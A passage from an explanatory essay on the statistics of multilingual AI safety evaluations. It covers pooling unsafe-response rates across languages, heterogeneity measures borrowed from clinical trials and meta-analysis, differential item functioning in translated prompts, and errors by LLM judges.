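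The test compares the smaller of the two sums with a critical value. At the 5% level, this value is 2.71 for two groups, 4.23 for three, 5.43 for four and 6.50 for five. Because the test uses the smaller sum, even very strong evidence of benefit in some groups can't make up for weak evidence of harm in the others.

In the earlier example, a system prompt cuts the unsafe rate in English from 6% to 2% and raises it in Korean from 2% to 6%. With 100 separate prompts for each of the four rates, both sums are about 2.1, below the threshold of 2.71. The test therefore doesn't establish a change of direction, even though an ordinary interaction test is significant (p = 0.04). With 500 prompts for each rate, both sums are about 10.5, so the test does establish one.

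### PLATO

The PLATO trial shows how hard it can be to decide whether sites can be pooled. It compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, ticagrelor and the older clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and related emergencies) in 43 countries. Wallentin and colleagues reported in 2009 that, within a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 11.7% on clopidogrel. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events in the two arms, was 0.84, and the difference was highly statistically significant.

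The estimated effect was reversed in the United States, where the hazard ratio among 1,413 patients was 1.27 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.75), compared with 0.81 (0.74 to 0.90) in the rest of the world. An ordinary interaction test gives a p-value of about 0.009. The Gail and Simon sums, calculated from the logarithms of the ratios, are about 2.1 for the US and 18 for everywhere else, and the smaller is below the threshold of 2.71. So there is fairly strong evidence that the effect differed, but not that ticagrelor was worse for Americans.

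In 2011, Mahaffey and colleagues examined whether the US result could be due to chance. They calculated that even if ticagrelor worked equally well everywhere, there was a 32% probability that at least one of the trial's four planned regions would favour clopidogrel. The original paper had also tested 33 subgroups and found three significant interactions, which isn't remarkable, since about 1.7 would be expected by chance. However, if the true hazard ratio in the US was 0.84, a result of 1.27 or worse would occur there only about 0.6% of the time. Both calculations are sound, but the 32% is the chance that any region favours clopidogrel by any amount, while the 0.6% is the chance of a result at least this bad in one particular country. The 0.6% deserves more weight if anyone had a reason to single out the US before seeing the data. The planned region was North America, where the interaction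 was only just significant (p = 0.045).

Mahaffey and colleagues then looked for an explanation among 37 factors, and only aspirin dose accounted for much of the difference. Patients in both arms generally took aspirin as well. In the US, 53.6% had a median dose of at least 300 mg a day, compared with 1.7% elsewhere. Ticagrelor's US label gives hazard ratios by aspirin dose, with ratios below 1 favouring ticagrelor. In the US, the ratio was 0.73 for patients on 100 mg or less and 1.62 for those on 300 mg or more. Outside the US, the ratios were 0.78 and 1.23.

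The best evidence for the aspirin explanation is that the same pattern appeared outside the US, though few patients there took high doses. There is still good reason to doubt it, because doctors chose the aspirin doses, so patients on high doses may have differed in other ways. The researchers also searched through 37 factors, which gave them a fair chance of finding one that fit by coincidence. Mahaffey and colleagues ruled out systematic errors in the conduct of the trial, but the *BMJ* reported new doubts about its data in 2024.

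The FDA asked for more analysis in late 2010 and approved ticagrelor in July 2011, with a boxed warning (its most prominent kind) against maintenance doses of aspirin above 100 mg. In effect, it accepted the worldwide result for American patients, but only with low-dose aspirin, the condition under which the result seemed to hold. This was reasonable even if the aspirin explanation was wrong, because low-dose aspirin was already common and the restriction put little burden on patients. E17, which came later, lists different doses of other medicines taken alongside the study drug among the factors to examine when results differ between regions.

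### Where the analogy with AI tests holds

These methods also work well for AI tests that compare two things within each condition. Suppose a developer tests a new safety filter in ten languages, with and without the filter in each. The filter is the treatment and the languages are the sites. As in a trial, a filter-by-language interaction means that the filter's effect differs between languages. The AI test can even be better than a trial, because testers can put the same prompt to the model with and without the filter. Crossover trials similarly give each patient both treatments, but the first may still affect the patient during the second. This isn't a problem for a model that starts each run afresh.

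The analogy with trials fails when the claim is about an absolute rate, such as "the unsafe rate is 2%." Comparison with a control arm cancels out much of a site's effect on the results, but a test of a single system has no control arm. Suppose the LLM judge wrongly flags 3% of safe responses in Korean and makes no other errors. Two versions of a system with true unsafe rates of 2% and 4% would then score about 4.9% and 6.9%. The difference between them would be nearly correct, but each rate would be about 3 percentage points too high. Pooling a difference across languages therefore only requires the difference to be similar in each, whereas applying one rate to every language requires both the true rates and the judge's errors to be similar.

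Whether results can be pooled also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a filter cuts the unsafe rate from 2% to 1% in English and from 16% to 8% in Korean. The relative effect is the same, so a developer could fairly say that the filter "halves unsafe responses" in either language, but no single unsafe rate describes both.

Regulators are wary of pooling in medical studies that have no control arm. FDA notes that the idea of a treatment interaction doesn't directly apply to these studies, so analysts can only compare outcomes between groups. The studies often have to meet a performance goal, a fixed number such as a complication rate below 10%. Lu and Xu, in *On Weighted Performance Goals in Medical Device Single-Arm Clinical Studies*, discuss what to do when two groups of patients are expected to differ. Current practice is to average the groups' goals using weights fixed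 in advance. Li and colleagues recommend against this, because a device can meet the average goal while failing one of the groups. If two equally large groups have goals of 5% and 15%, the combined goal is 10%. A device with complication rates of 8% and 10% passes with an average of 9%, even though the first group's 8% exceeds its 5% limit. Similarly, an unsafe rate averaged over languages can meet a single release threshold even when the rate in one language is too high.

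Trial organisers also try to make sites alike through shared training, common definitions and monitoring, whereas the conditions in a safety evaluation are meant to differ. Testers can standardise the prompts' intent and the labeling policy, but they can't make Korean the same as English, or a coding agent the same as a chat app. They therefore have less reason than trial organisers to presume that results agree across conditions.

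Results that testers shouldn't average can still be worth combining to find rare problems. ICH recommends combining safety data from everyone who has taken a drug, because the largest sample gives the best chance of spotting rare side effects, but it cautions that rates from the combined data are hard to interpret without a comparison group. AI testers can likewise search transcripts from all languages and scaffolds together for rare failures, then measure how often each failure occurs in the conditions where it appeared.

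## What do heterogeneity statistics show?

Meta-analysts combine studies by separate teams and have developed statistics to measure how much the results disagree. These studies often differ in their patients, doses and lengths of follow-up, whereas the sites in a single clinical trial follow one protocol and so start out fairly alike. AI testers can use the same statistics if they treat each language or scaffold as a study and its unsafe rate as the result.

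Analysts usually convert each rate $r$ to log-odds, $y = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$. A rate can't fall below zero, which makes the error around a very low rate lopsided, while log-odds can take any value. In the five-language example, the chatbot's 1% in languages A to D becomes −4.60 and its 16% in language E becomes −1.66. With $x$ unsafe responses to $n$ prompts, the standard error of the log-odds is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{n-x}}$$

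which gives 0.32 for each of A to D and 0.086 for E.

### Four statistics and what they measure

Cochran's Q, named after the statistician William Cochran, tests whether chance alone could explain the differences. Give each of the $k$ conditions a precision $u_i = 1/s_i^2$, take the average $\bar{y}$ weighted by precision, and add up the squared distances from it:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{\sum u_i y_i}{\sum u_i}, \qquad Q = \sum u_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2$$

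Q for the five languages is 264. If their true rates were all equal, Q would be about $k-1$ on average, which is 4 here, and would exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty.

Q tends to grow with the number of conditions, so its size is hard to interpret. Higgins and Thompson looked for a measure without this problem in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002), and their I² has become the most common one. It is the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences and not from sampling error:

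$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}$$

(If this is negative, analysts report zero.) For the five languages it is 260/264, or about 98%.

The between-condition variance τ² measures how much the true values differ. The simplest estimate, by DerSimonian and Laird, is

$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum u_i - \sum u_i^2 / \sum u_i}$$

or zero if that is negative. Here τ² is 3.8, so the standard deviation τ is about 1.96. In a language one standard deviation above the middle, the odds of an unsafe response would be about seven times as high as in the middle.

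The prediction interval turns τ into a range of rates. If $M$ is the average log-odds from a model that allows for real differences and $SE$ is its standard error, the interval is

$$M \pm t \sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

where $t$ comes from a t-distribution, in the original version with $k-2$ degrees of freedom. A confidence interval only covers uncertainty about the average. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, show the difference with two invented sets of ten blood pressure studies. Both have an average effect of −0.33 and a 95% confidence interval of −0.48 to −0.18. In one set, the studies differ only by chance. In the other, they really differ, and the prediction interval runs from −0.76 to 0.09, so the drug may not work in some settings.

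This happens often with real treatments. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, examined 479 meta-analyses with a statistically significant average effect and some sign of heterogeneity. In 72% of them, the prediction interval included the possibility of no effect, and in 20% it included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction.

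### Four averages from the same data

The five languages also show how much a pooled rate depends on the method:

| Method | Weight of each of A to D | Weight of E | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge all responses | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Fixed-effect, raw rates | 24.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Fixed-effect, log-odds | 5.7% | 77.2% | 8.9% |
| Random-effects, log-odds | 19.9% | 20.4% | 1.8% |

A fixed-effect average weights each result by its precision. If all the conditions share one true rate, this is the most accurate way to estimate it. But the precision of an unsafe rate depends on the rate itself. On the raw scale, precision is $n/(r(1-r))$, which is largest for the lowest rates, so the four safe languages get nearly all the weight. On the log-odds scale, it is $n\,r(1-r)$, and E gets most of the weight because it had the most failures. The same data therefore give an average of 1.3% (95%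 interval 1.0% to 1.6%) on the raw scale and 8.9% (7.8% to 10.2%) on the log-odds scale.

No language has a rate near 8.9%. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of medical evidence. When results are heterogeneous, a fixed-effect estimate may describe an effect that exists in no population and have a confidence interval that is both meaningless and too narrow.

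A random-effects model assumes that the true values differ and follow some distribution, usually a normal one. The weights become $1/(s_i^2 + \tau^2)$, which are nearly equal when $\tau^2$ is much larger than the sampling variances $s_i^2$, as it is here. The pooled estimate of 1.8% is still lower than the 4.0% that equal weights give on raw rates, because the model averages log-odds and then converts back. This reduces the influence of one high value, much as a geometric mean does. The 1.8% is an estimate for the median language, not the share of unsafe responses across all five, which is 4.0% when the languages get equal traffic.

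Many researchers misread random-effects averages. Riley and colleagues checked 44 Cochrane reviews that used a random-effects average, and none correctly described it as the average of effects that differ between studies. Deeks and colleagues don't recommend either the fixed-effect or the random-effects model over the other, but they say analysts should never choose between them based on a heterogeneity test.

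### Why five languages are weak evidence about a sixth

For the five languages, the random-effects average is −4.00 on the log-odds scale with a standard error of 0.88. With 3 degrees of freedom $t$ is 3.18, so the 95% prediction interval is

$$-4.00 \pm 3.18\sqrt{3.82 + 0.78} = -10.8 \text{ to } 2.8$$

Converted back to rates, the interval runs from 0.002% to 94%, so it excludes almost no plausible unsafe rate for a sixth language.

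Other reasonable methods give different intervals. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that the $k-2$ degrees of freedom have no convincing theoretical basis. Using $k-1$, as the Cochrane handbook does, changes the interval to 0.005% to 88%. The choice of estimator for τ² matters more. DerSimonian and Laird's method measures spread around the fixed-effect average, which language E dominates, and gives 3.8, although the plain variance of the five log-odds is only 1.7. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), now the default in Cochrane's software, gives 1.75. With REML and 4 degrees of freedom, the interval is 0.03% to 51%, which is much narrower but still useless for deciding whether to release the chatbot in a sixth language.

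The interval is so wide because all the evidence of variation comes from one language. If the testers had tried only A to D, where all four rates are 1%, Q and τ² would be zero and the same method would give a 95% prediction interval of 0.5% to 2.0%. After launching in language E, they would have found a rate of 16%. A narrow interval from a few similar conditions may mean only that the testers haven't yet tried a condition with a high rate.

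Mátrai and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. The method they tested covers the right share of true effects on average, even with very few studies. But with five studies and high heterogeneity, about 60% of its "95%" intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects. A minority covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. A tester with a single interval can't tell whether it covers nearly all of the true effects or far fewer.

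The model also assumes that log-odds follow a normal distribution across languages, but four identical values and one far away don't look normal. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the expected share of comparable settings beyond a given threshold. With a 2% limit on the unsafe rate, the model estimates that about 48% of languages exceed it, although only one of the five measured languages does. The languages may fall into two groups, those the safety training covered well and those it didn't, but five data points are too few to tell.

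A cruder argument does not assume a normal distribution. If all six languages were drawn at random from the same population, the sixth would have a one-in-six chance of being the worst. But nobody picks test languages at random. IntHout and colleagues caution that a prediction interval only applies to settings similar to those already studied, and a language with little text online may not be similar to five languages with a lot of it.

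### Where the statistics mislead

People often read I² as the amount of variation, but it is a proportion, and it rises with sample size. Suppose five languages have unsafe rates of 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2%, and the measured rates match these exactly at every sample size:

| Prompts per language | Q | p-value | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 0.28 | 21% |
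| 100,000 | 50.9 | below 0.001 | 92% |

Every row has the same set of rates, and the differences between those rates are trivial for most purposes. Under Cochrane's rough guide, an I² of 75% or more is "considerable" heterogeneity, but the guide is for randomised trials, which compare two treatments and are often small. Studies that measure a single rate in a large sample routinely produce higher values. In an overview of 134 meta-analyses of how common various conditions are, Migliavaca and colleagues found a median I² of 96.9%. Safety evaluations with thousands of prompts per condition also measure single rates in large samples, so a high I² alone is a poor reason not to pool them.

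Q has the opposite weakness when studies are small or few. Like the interaction tests in clinical trials, it often misses real differences. If testers run 50 prompts in each of five languages and find one unsafe response in each of the first four and five in the last, the rates are 2% and 10%. Q is only 6.0, with a p-value of 0.20, so this fivefold difference would not be statistically significant even at the 0.10 threshold that Deeks and colleagues mention.

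Estimates of heterogeneity are uncertain. *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* (Ioannidis, Patsopoulos and Evangelou, 2007) found that meta-analyses rarely report this uncertainty. In the original five-language data, a standard method (the Q-profile) gives 95% intervals of 0.6 to 14 for τ² and 91% to 99.6% for I². The languages certainly differ, but the typical size of the differences is very uncertain.

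### Conditions with no failures

A different problem arises when a system gives no unsafe responses in one language. Suppose language A had none in 1,000 prompts. On the raw scale, its estimated variance is zero and its precision infinite, so the fixed-effect average is exactly 0% regardless of the results in the other languages. On the log-odds scale, its estimate is minus infinity, which software usually avoids by adding 0.5 to each count. Language A then has a precision of about 0.5, compared with 134 for E, so the safest language has almost no influence on the average.

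Deeks and colleagues advise against using inverse-variance methods, including DerSimonian and Laird's, for rare events. For a single system, testers can instead fit a simple hierarchical model directly to the counts, using logistic regression with a random term for each language. This model needs no correction for zeros.

When testers compare two versions of a system, such as one with a new filter and one without, they can use the Peto method. It estimates the odds ratio from the gap between observed and expected failures, and it works even if one version had no failures. In simulations with event rates below 1%, it was the least biased method as long as the two groups were similar in size and the effect wasn't very large. If neither version failed in a language, testers should report that result because it suggests that both versions are fairly safe there. It doesn't help to estimate the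 ratio, though, since two very low failure rates could be equal or differ tenfold.

### Translated prompts are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that each response is a separate piece of evidence. In most multilingual tests, the testers write one set of prompts and translate it. A prompt that gets round the safeguards in English may well do so in French, in which case the French failure partly repeats the English one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives MGSM, a translated mathematics benchmark, as an example of such clustering. If analysts ignore it, their error bars may be too narrow.

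*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual formula for how much clustering inflates the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

where $m$ is the average number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of prompts in each of five languages, and testers use 1,000 prompts translated into all five. Treating the 5,000 responses as independent gives the overall rate a standard error of 0.20 pp. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the standard error is 0.34 pp, as if there had been only 1,667 independent responses. If every prompt had the same outcome in all languages, the other four languages would add nothing to the precision of the average.

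Testers don't need to know ρ, because they can estimate the extra variance directly. Let $z_{ic}$ be 1 if response $i$ to prompt $c$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, let $\bar{z}$ be the overall rate, and let $N$ be the total number of responses. The clustered standard error is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (z_{ic}-\bar{z})(z_{jc}-\bar{z})}$$

where $SE$ is the ordinary standard error. The added term is large when the same prompts fail in several languages. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), a model with a random term for each cluster gives an equivalent answer if the correlation is the same in every cluster. The formula above still works when it isn't, for instance when some prompts change more in translation than others.

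The clusters should be prompts, not languages, because clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50, so a thousand prompts are plenty and five languages are far too few.

Shared prompts make comparisons between languages more precise, though, because some prompts are harder to refuse in any language and that shared difficulty cancels out. In the example, the difference between two languages has a standard error of 0.63 pp with separate prompts but 0.44 pp with translated ones. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), which used the same prompts in six languages, warns that treating repeats as independent produces too many false alarms. That is true of averages, but in a simple comparison between languages, treating repeats as independent usually makes real differences harder to detect. The study avoided the problem by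 using a model with a random term for each prompt.

The Q described above requires independent results too. Cochran devised a different test, also called Cochran's Q, for matched yes-or-no outcomes, and that test is the appropriate one when every prompt appears in every language.

### Should anyone report the mean?

Suppose the evaluators have done all this correctly and the languages clearly differ. Statisticians disagree about whether they should still publish an average.

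Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2022), in *Meaningless Means*, argue that many averages in behavioural science have no meaning. Walking can bring people closer to the kitchen, burn calories or take them off a cliff. A researcher could put these effects on one scale and average them, but the average would describe nothing. They also compare some averages to asking whether objects are light or heavy on average, where the answer depends on which objects are chosen. In *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), Simmons suggests taking such an average only as "evidence that there are numbers". The three do accept averages of studies with identical manipulations and measures.

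Much of this applies to safety tests. Benchmarks mostly cover languages for which someone already had translators and data, so an average over languages depends on that selection. An average over very different harms, such as defamation and instructions for making a weapon, is even more like the walking example.

Cochrane reviewers who refused to pool results because of statistical heterogeneity followed no consistent standard. *Reasons or excuses for avoiding meta-analysis in forest plots* (Ioannidis, Patsopoulos and Rothstein, 2008) examined 1,739 Cochrane reviews that plotted the results of individual studies and found that 135 had plots with no summary estimate. Where reviewers had refused to pool because of statistical heterogeneity, the median I² was 71%, but other reviewers had pooled 86 sets of studies with a higher I².

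Ioannidis and colleagues also point out that readers who get no summary make their own, often by counting significant results. If a treatment works but two studies each have only a 40% chance of detecting it, both will detect it 16% of the time, and a reader who counts will probably conclude that the evidence is mixed. Similarly, a buyer who sees unsafe rates for twenty languages and no average may rely on the English one. Deeks and colleagues add that combining different kinds of studies is reasonable when the question is broad enough to cover them all, but they still list leaving out the average as an option, particularly when effects point in opposite directions.

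Some researchers use the width of the prediction interval to decide whether to report an average. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of studies on breathlessness, gave no pooled figure when the interval was wider than 10 percentage points. By that rule, the five languages would get no average. *Response to commentary on “pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia”* (2025), which defends a pooled analysis of a few small studies of a cancer drug, kept the average and left out the prediction interval, arguing that it could run from near 0% to 100% and would confuse readers. But an interval that wide fairly describes how little such studies reveal about the next group of patients, and an average with only a confidence interval looks far more informative than it is.

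For safety tests, whether a pooled average is meaningful depends more on the source of its weights than on the amount of heterogeneity. The use-weighted 1.15% from the original example describes a stated mix of requests. If language E were at 60%, the average would be higher but just as meaningful. The fixed-effect 8.9% describes no such mix, and it would have fallen to 4.3% if the testers had run 10,000 prompts in language A and again found 1% unsafe. Simonsohn and colleagues' objection is decisive against averages like the fixed-effect one, but much weaker against an average whose weights describe a real mix of requests. Reports should show the separate rates next to either kind of average.

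## Does a translated test still measure the same thing?

Heterogeneity statistics show how far apart the measured rates are, but not why. If a system has an unsafe rate of 2% in English and 6% in Swahili, it may really be less safe in Swahili. The translation may also have changed the meaning of the prompts, or the judge may make more mistakes in Swahili. In those cases, the average of the two rates would reflect differences in the test as well as the system's behavior.

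Psychologists have the same problem when they translate an exam or a personality test. They call the property they need measurement invariance, which William Meredith set out in 1993, as Kumar (2026) recounts in *Lost in Translation*. Write $\theta$ for a system's robustness (its underlying tendency to respond safely to harmful requests), $X$ for its result on a prompt and $L$ for the language. The test is invariant if

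$$P(X \mid \theta, L) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

for every prompt and language. A system can be less robust in Swahili than in English without breaking this rule. The rule only requires that equally robust systems have the same chance of passing a prompt, whichever language they take it in.

An item that breaks the rule shows differential item functioning, or DIF. A maths question about baseball scores may be harder for pupils in a country where nobody plays baseball, even if they are just as good at maths. Earlier studies of aptitude tests for people traced DIF in translated questions to changes in wording, format and cultural familiarity, according to Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*

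Like a judge's false alarms, DIF affects some claims more than others. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts become harmless in translation, every system answers them, and the judge marks all the answers unsafe. Every system's unsafe rate in that language then rises by about 3 percentage points. This hardly affects a comparison of two systems within the language, but it distorts a comparison with English or a rate pooled over both languages.

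### Two conditions for comparing rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, the share of harmful requests on which testers got a system to comply. They wrote about comparing systems and attack methods, but the conditions apply equally well to comparing languages.

The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the two rates to measure quantities worth comparing. Their example is a trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. A larger sample would not fix that comparison. A safety tester would make the same mistake by giving a system one try at each prompt in English and ten in Korean, and counting a prompt as failed if any try fails. With a 2% chance of failure on each independent try, the failure rates would be 2% in English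 and 18% in Korean.

The other condition is measurement validity, which means each rate must accurately measure the quantity it stands for. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Of the ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, they considered only one a clear violation. A system that answers the other nine gets a worse score without being less safe.

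### Separating the system, the prompt and the language

A raw unsafe rate can't show which of these things caused a failure. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, try to separate them with item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from the same table of answers. Here the pupils are language models and the questions are harmful prompts. The probability that system $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

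$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | how robust the system is in English |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | how much more or less robust this system is in language $L$ |
| $\beta_i$ | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
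| $\gamma_L$ | how much harder language $L$ makes every prompt, for every system |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | how much harder this prompt is in language $L$, beyond what the other terms explain |
| $\alpha_i$ | discrimination, or how sharply the prompt separates robust systems from weak ones |

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. The prompt-specific gap $\tau$ is the DIF term.

In a made-up example, a system has $\theta = 3$ and a prompt has $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. The chance of an unsafe response is 4.7% in English. It rises to 7.6% in a language with $\gamma = 0.5$, and to 38% if the prompt also has $\tau = 2$ in that language.

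The data alone can't determine these values. If every prompt fails more often in Swahili, the equation gives the same predictions with a high $\gamma$ as with a positive $\tau$ for every prompt. Testers therefore use anchor items, which they assume have no gap of their own. They estimate the overall effect of the language from the anchors and measure every other prompt's gap against them.

Choosing anchors is somewhat circular, because testers need a common scale to see which prompts are invariant and need invariant prompts to build the scale. Zhang and colleagues first dropped prompts that nearly every system passed or failed. For each remaining prompt, they computed the difference in behaviour between English and each other language, then kept the 40 prompts with the smallest average difference. Their method pulls $\tau$ strongly towards zero for these 40 and more weakly for the rest. A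 stricter standard procedure found no prompts that were invariant in all ten languages.

The 40 anchors are better than the other candidates but still imperfect. In a separate check for gaps that vary with the system's robustness, the average anchor was flagged in 3.0 of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with planted gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, split equally between the two directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors had one. When the gaps all went in the same direction, 60% did, which is worse than picking at random. So the method is weakest when translation shifts many prompts the same way, which seems quite possible for a language with poor translations.

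### What the model found

Zhang and colleagues gave 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most were smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and each was tested at up to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million responses.

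Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English. These 22 include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek's model, so they aren't independent results. With one configuration per model, the count is 6 of 16. The effect is still large for Grok, whose unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts doesn't explain the gap. In an audit of Grok's responses in English and three low-resource languages (those with little text available for training), only 2.2% showed incomprehension, and removing them changed the rates by less than 1 percentage point. On a different set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English.

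Other systems, including many GPT configurations, did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The effect of language therefore changes direction between systems (a qualitative interaction), and an average over systems would hide this. For this reason, testers also can't convert English results to Swahili results with a single correction.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps, but the worst translation errors produced some of the largest gaps. Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they rated, although these were supposed to be native-quality. In Bengali, a request to "hot-wire a car" without setting off the alarm became a request to warm one up, and the judge marked 57% of the responses unsafe. A handful of errors like this barely affects a correlation over thousands of prompts, but it can easily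 distort the result for a small category such as theft.

The same prompt had one of the 15 largest gaps in seven languages, including Italian, where mistranslation is a less obvious explanation. English may be the exception, because "hot-wire" is so strongly associated with theft that systems refuse the prompt immediately. When English is the reference language, a prompt that systems refuse especially readily in English looks unusually dangerous in every other language.

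Some gaps between languages remain even when the translation is good. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One of those 12 was a request for an American's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

I think removing a question because it shows DIF would often be a mistake in a safety test, although examiners in school testing usually treat DIF as a fault and consider doing so. If a system refuses a request in English but gives dangerous help in response to an accurate Javanese translation, the gap is a real weakness and belongs in the Javanese unsafe rate. The gap should be excluded if it comes from a translation error, such as one that turns the request into a question about warming up a car. We can't tell these cases apart from the size of $\tau$, so somebody who knows the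 language has to read the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their model could predict results in a language it had never seen, leaving out one language at a time. Its average AUC for telling safe responses from unsafe ones was 0.875, compared with 0.701 using only each system's overall rate and 0.5 for random guessing. This is good evidence that robust systems and hard prompts stay recognisable across languages. But the AUC was the same without $\tau$, as one would expect, because nobody can estimate a prompt's gap in a language without data from that language. They also didn't compare the model with a simpler predictor, each prompt's average rate in the other languages, which might have done nearly as well.

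AUC only measures ranking. A new language could double the chance of failure on every prompt and leave the AUC unchanged. An AUC of 0.875 therefore doesn't show that anyone can predict the unsafe rate in an untested language.

The study is also limited because all its prompts were originally written in English and humans checked the judge on only 30 responses per language. The evaluators relied on Google Translate for languages where they had no native speaker. In Swahili, the human check agreed with the judge on all 30 responses, but that result is compatible with a judge that is wrong nearly 10% of the time.

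### Evidence from other translated tests

Dhar and colleagues asked a similar question about capability tests. They ran 102 models on maths problems in 11 languages and 103 models on general knowledge questions in seven, and fitted separate item response models for each language. Item difficulty carried over moderately, with an average correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of languages, but discrimination hardly did, with a correlation of about 0.1.

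This is a reason for caution about the safety model above, which assumes that each prompt has the same discrimination $\alpha_i$ in every language. If that assumption were wrong, the gaps would vary with a system's robustness, as they did even among the anchors. The evidence is indirect, though, because Dhar and colleagues tested maths and knowledge in open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, not refusals in commercial ones.

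Dhar and colleagues then used anchor items to remove each language's overall difficulty and looked for DIF in the remaining questions. On average, they found it in 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the knowledge questions. Among the affected questions, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. They conclude that the instability lies in particular items rather than whole languages, so testers could fix it by retranslating or removing those items. This is only partly reassuring, because 69% of the knowledge questions were affected in Swahili, and it is hard to tell which items are the exceptions when most of a test needs fixing.

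Model rankings were more consistent across languages than the difficulty of individual questions. When Dhar and colleagues selected half the maths problems by their difficulty in one language, the resulting ranking of models had a correlation of about 0.95 with the ranking on the full set in another language. Changes in the difficulty of individual questions largely cancel out when the task is to rank many models of very different ability.

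Kumar's study of bias tests shows that a difference in averages can be misleading. Ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters rated pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, in English and seven other languages. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The average was 0.536 in English and lower in all 70 pairings of a model with another language, which looks like less bias outside English.

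Kumar also reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back, to see how much scores move for reasons unrelated to language. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain. But an item's English score correlated at only 0.23 with its translated score, compared with 0.48 with its reworded English score. Restricting the comparison to faithful translations raised the 0.23 only to 0.27. In most languages the scores were also about as far from 0.5 as in English, so the models still had preferences, but different ones that cancelled out more in the average.

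Kumar concludes that a lower average doesn't show that a model is less biased. The study used small models and machine translations, and a model's preference between two sentences may be a poor guide to what it writes. The method is still useful for safety tests. If rewording English prompts changes the unsafe rate by 2 percentage points, a gap of the same size between English and Korean isn't good evidence of a language effect.

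### When the judge is worse in one language

Even a perfect translation can give misleading rates if the judge reads one language better than the other. Suppose a system's true unsafe rate is 10% in both of two languages:

| | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 10% | 10% |
| Unsafe responses the judge catches | 90% | 60% |
| Safe responses the judge wrongly flags | 2% | 2% |
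| Observed unsafe rate | 10.8% | 7.8% |

The observed rate is $0.9 \times 10\% + 0.02 \times 90\% = 10.8\%$ in language 1 and $0.6 \times 10\% + 0.02 \times 90\% = 7.8\%$ in language 2. With 1,000 responses in each language, the gap is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Collecting more responses would only make testers more confident that the system is safer in language 2.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true unsafe response rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed unsafe responses on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

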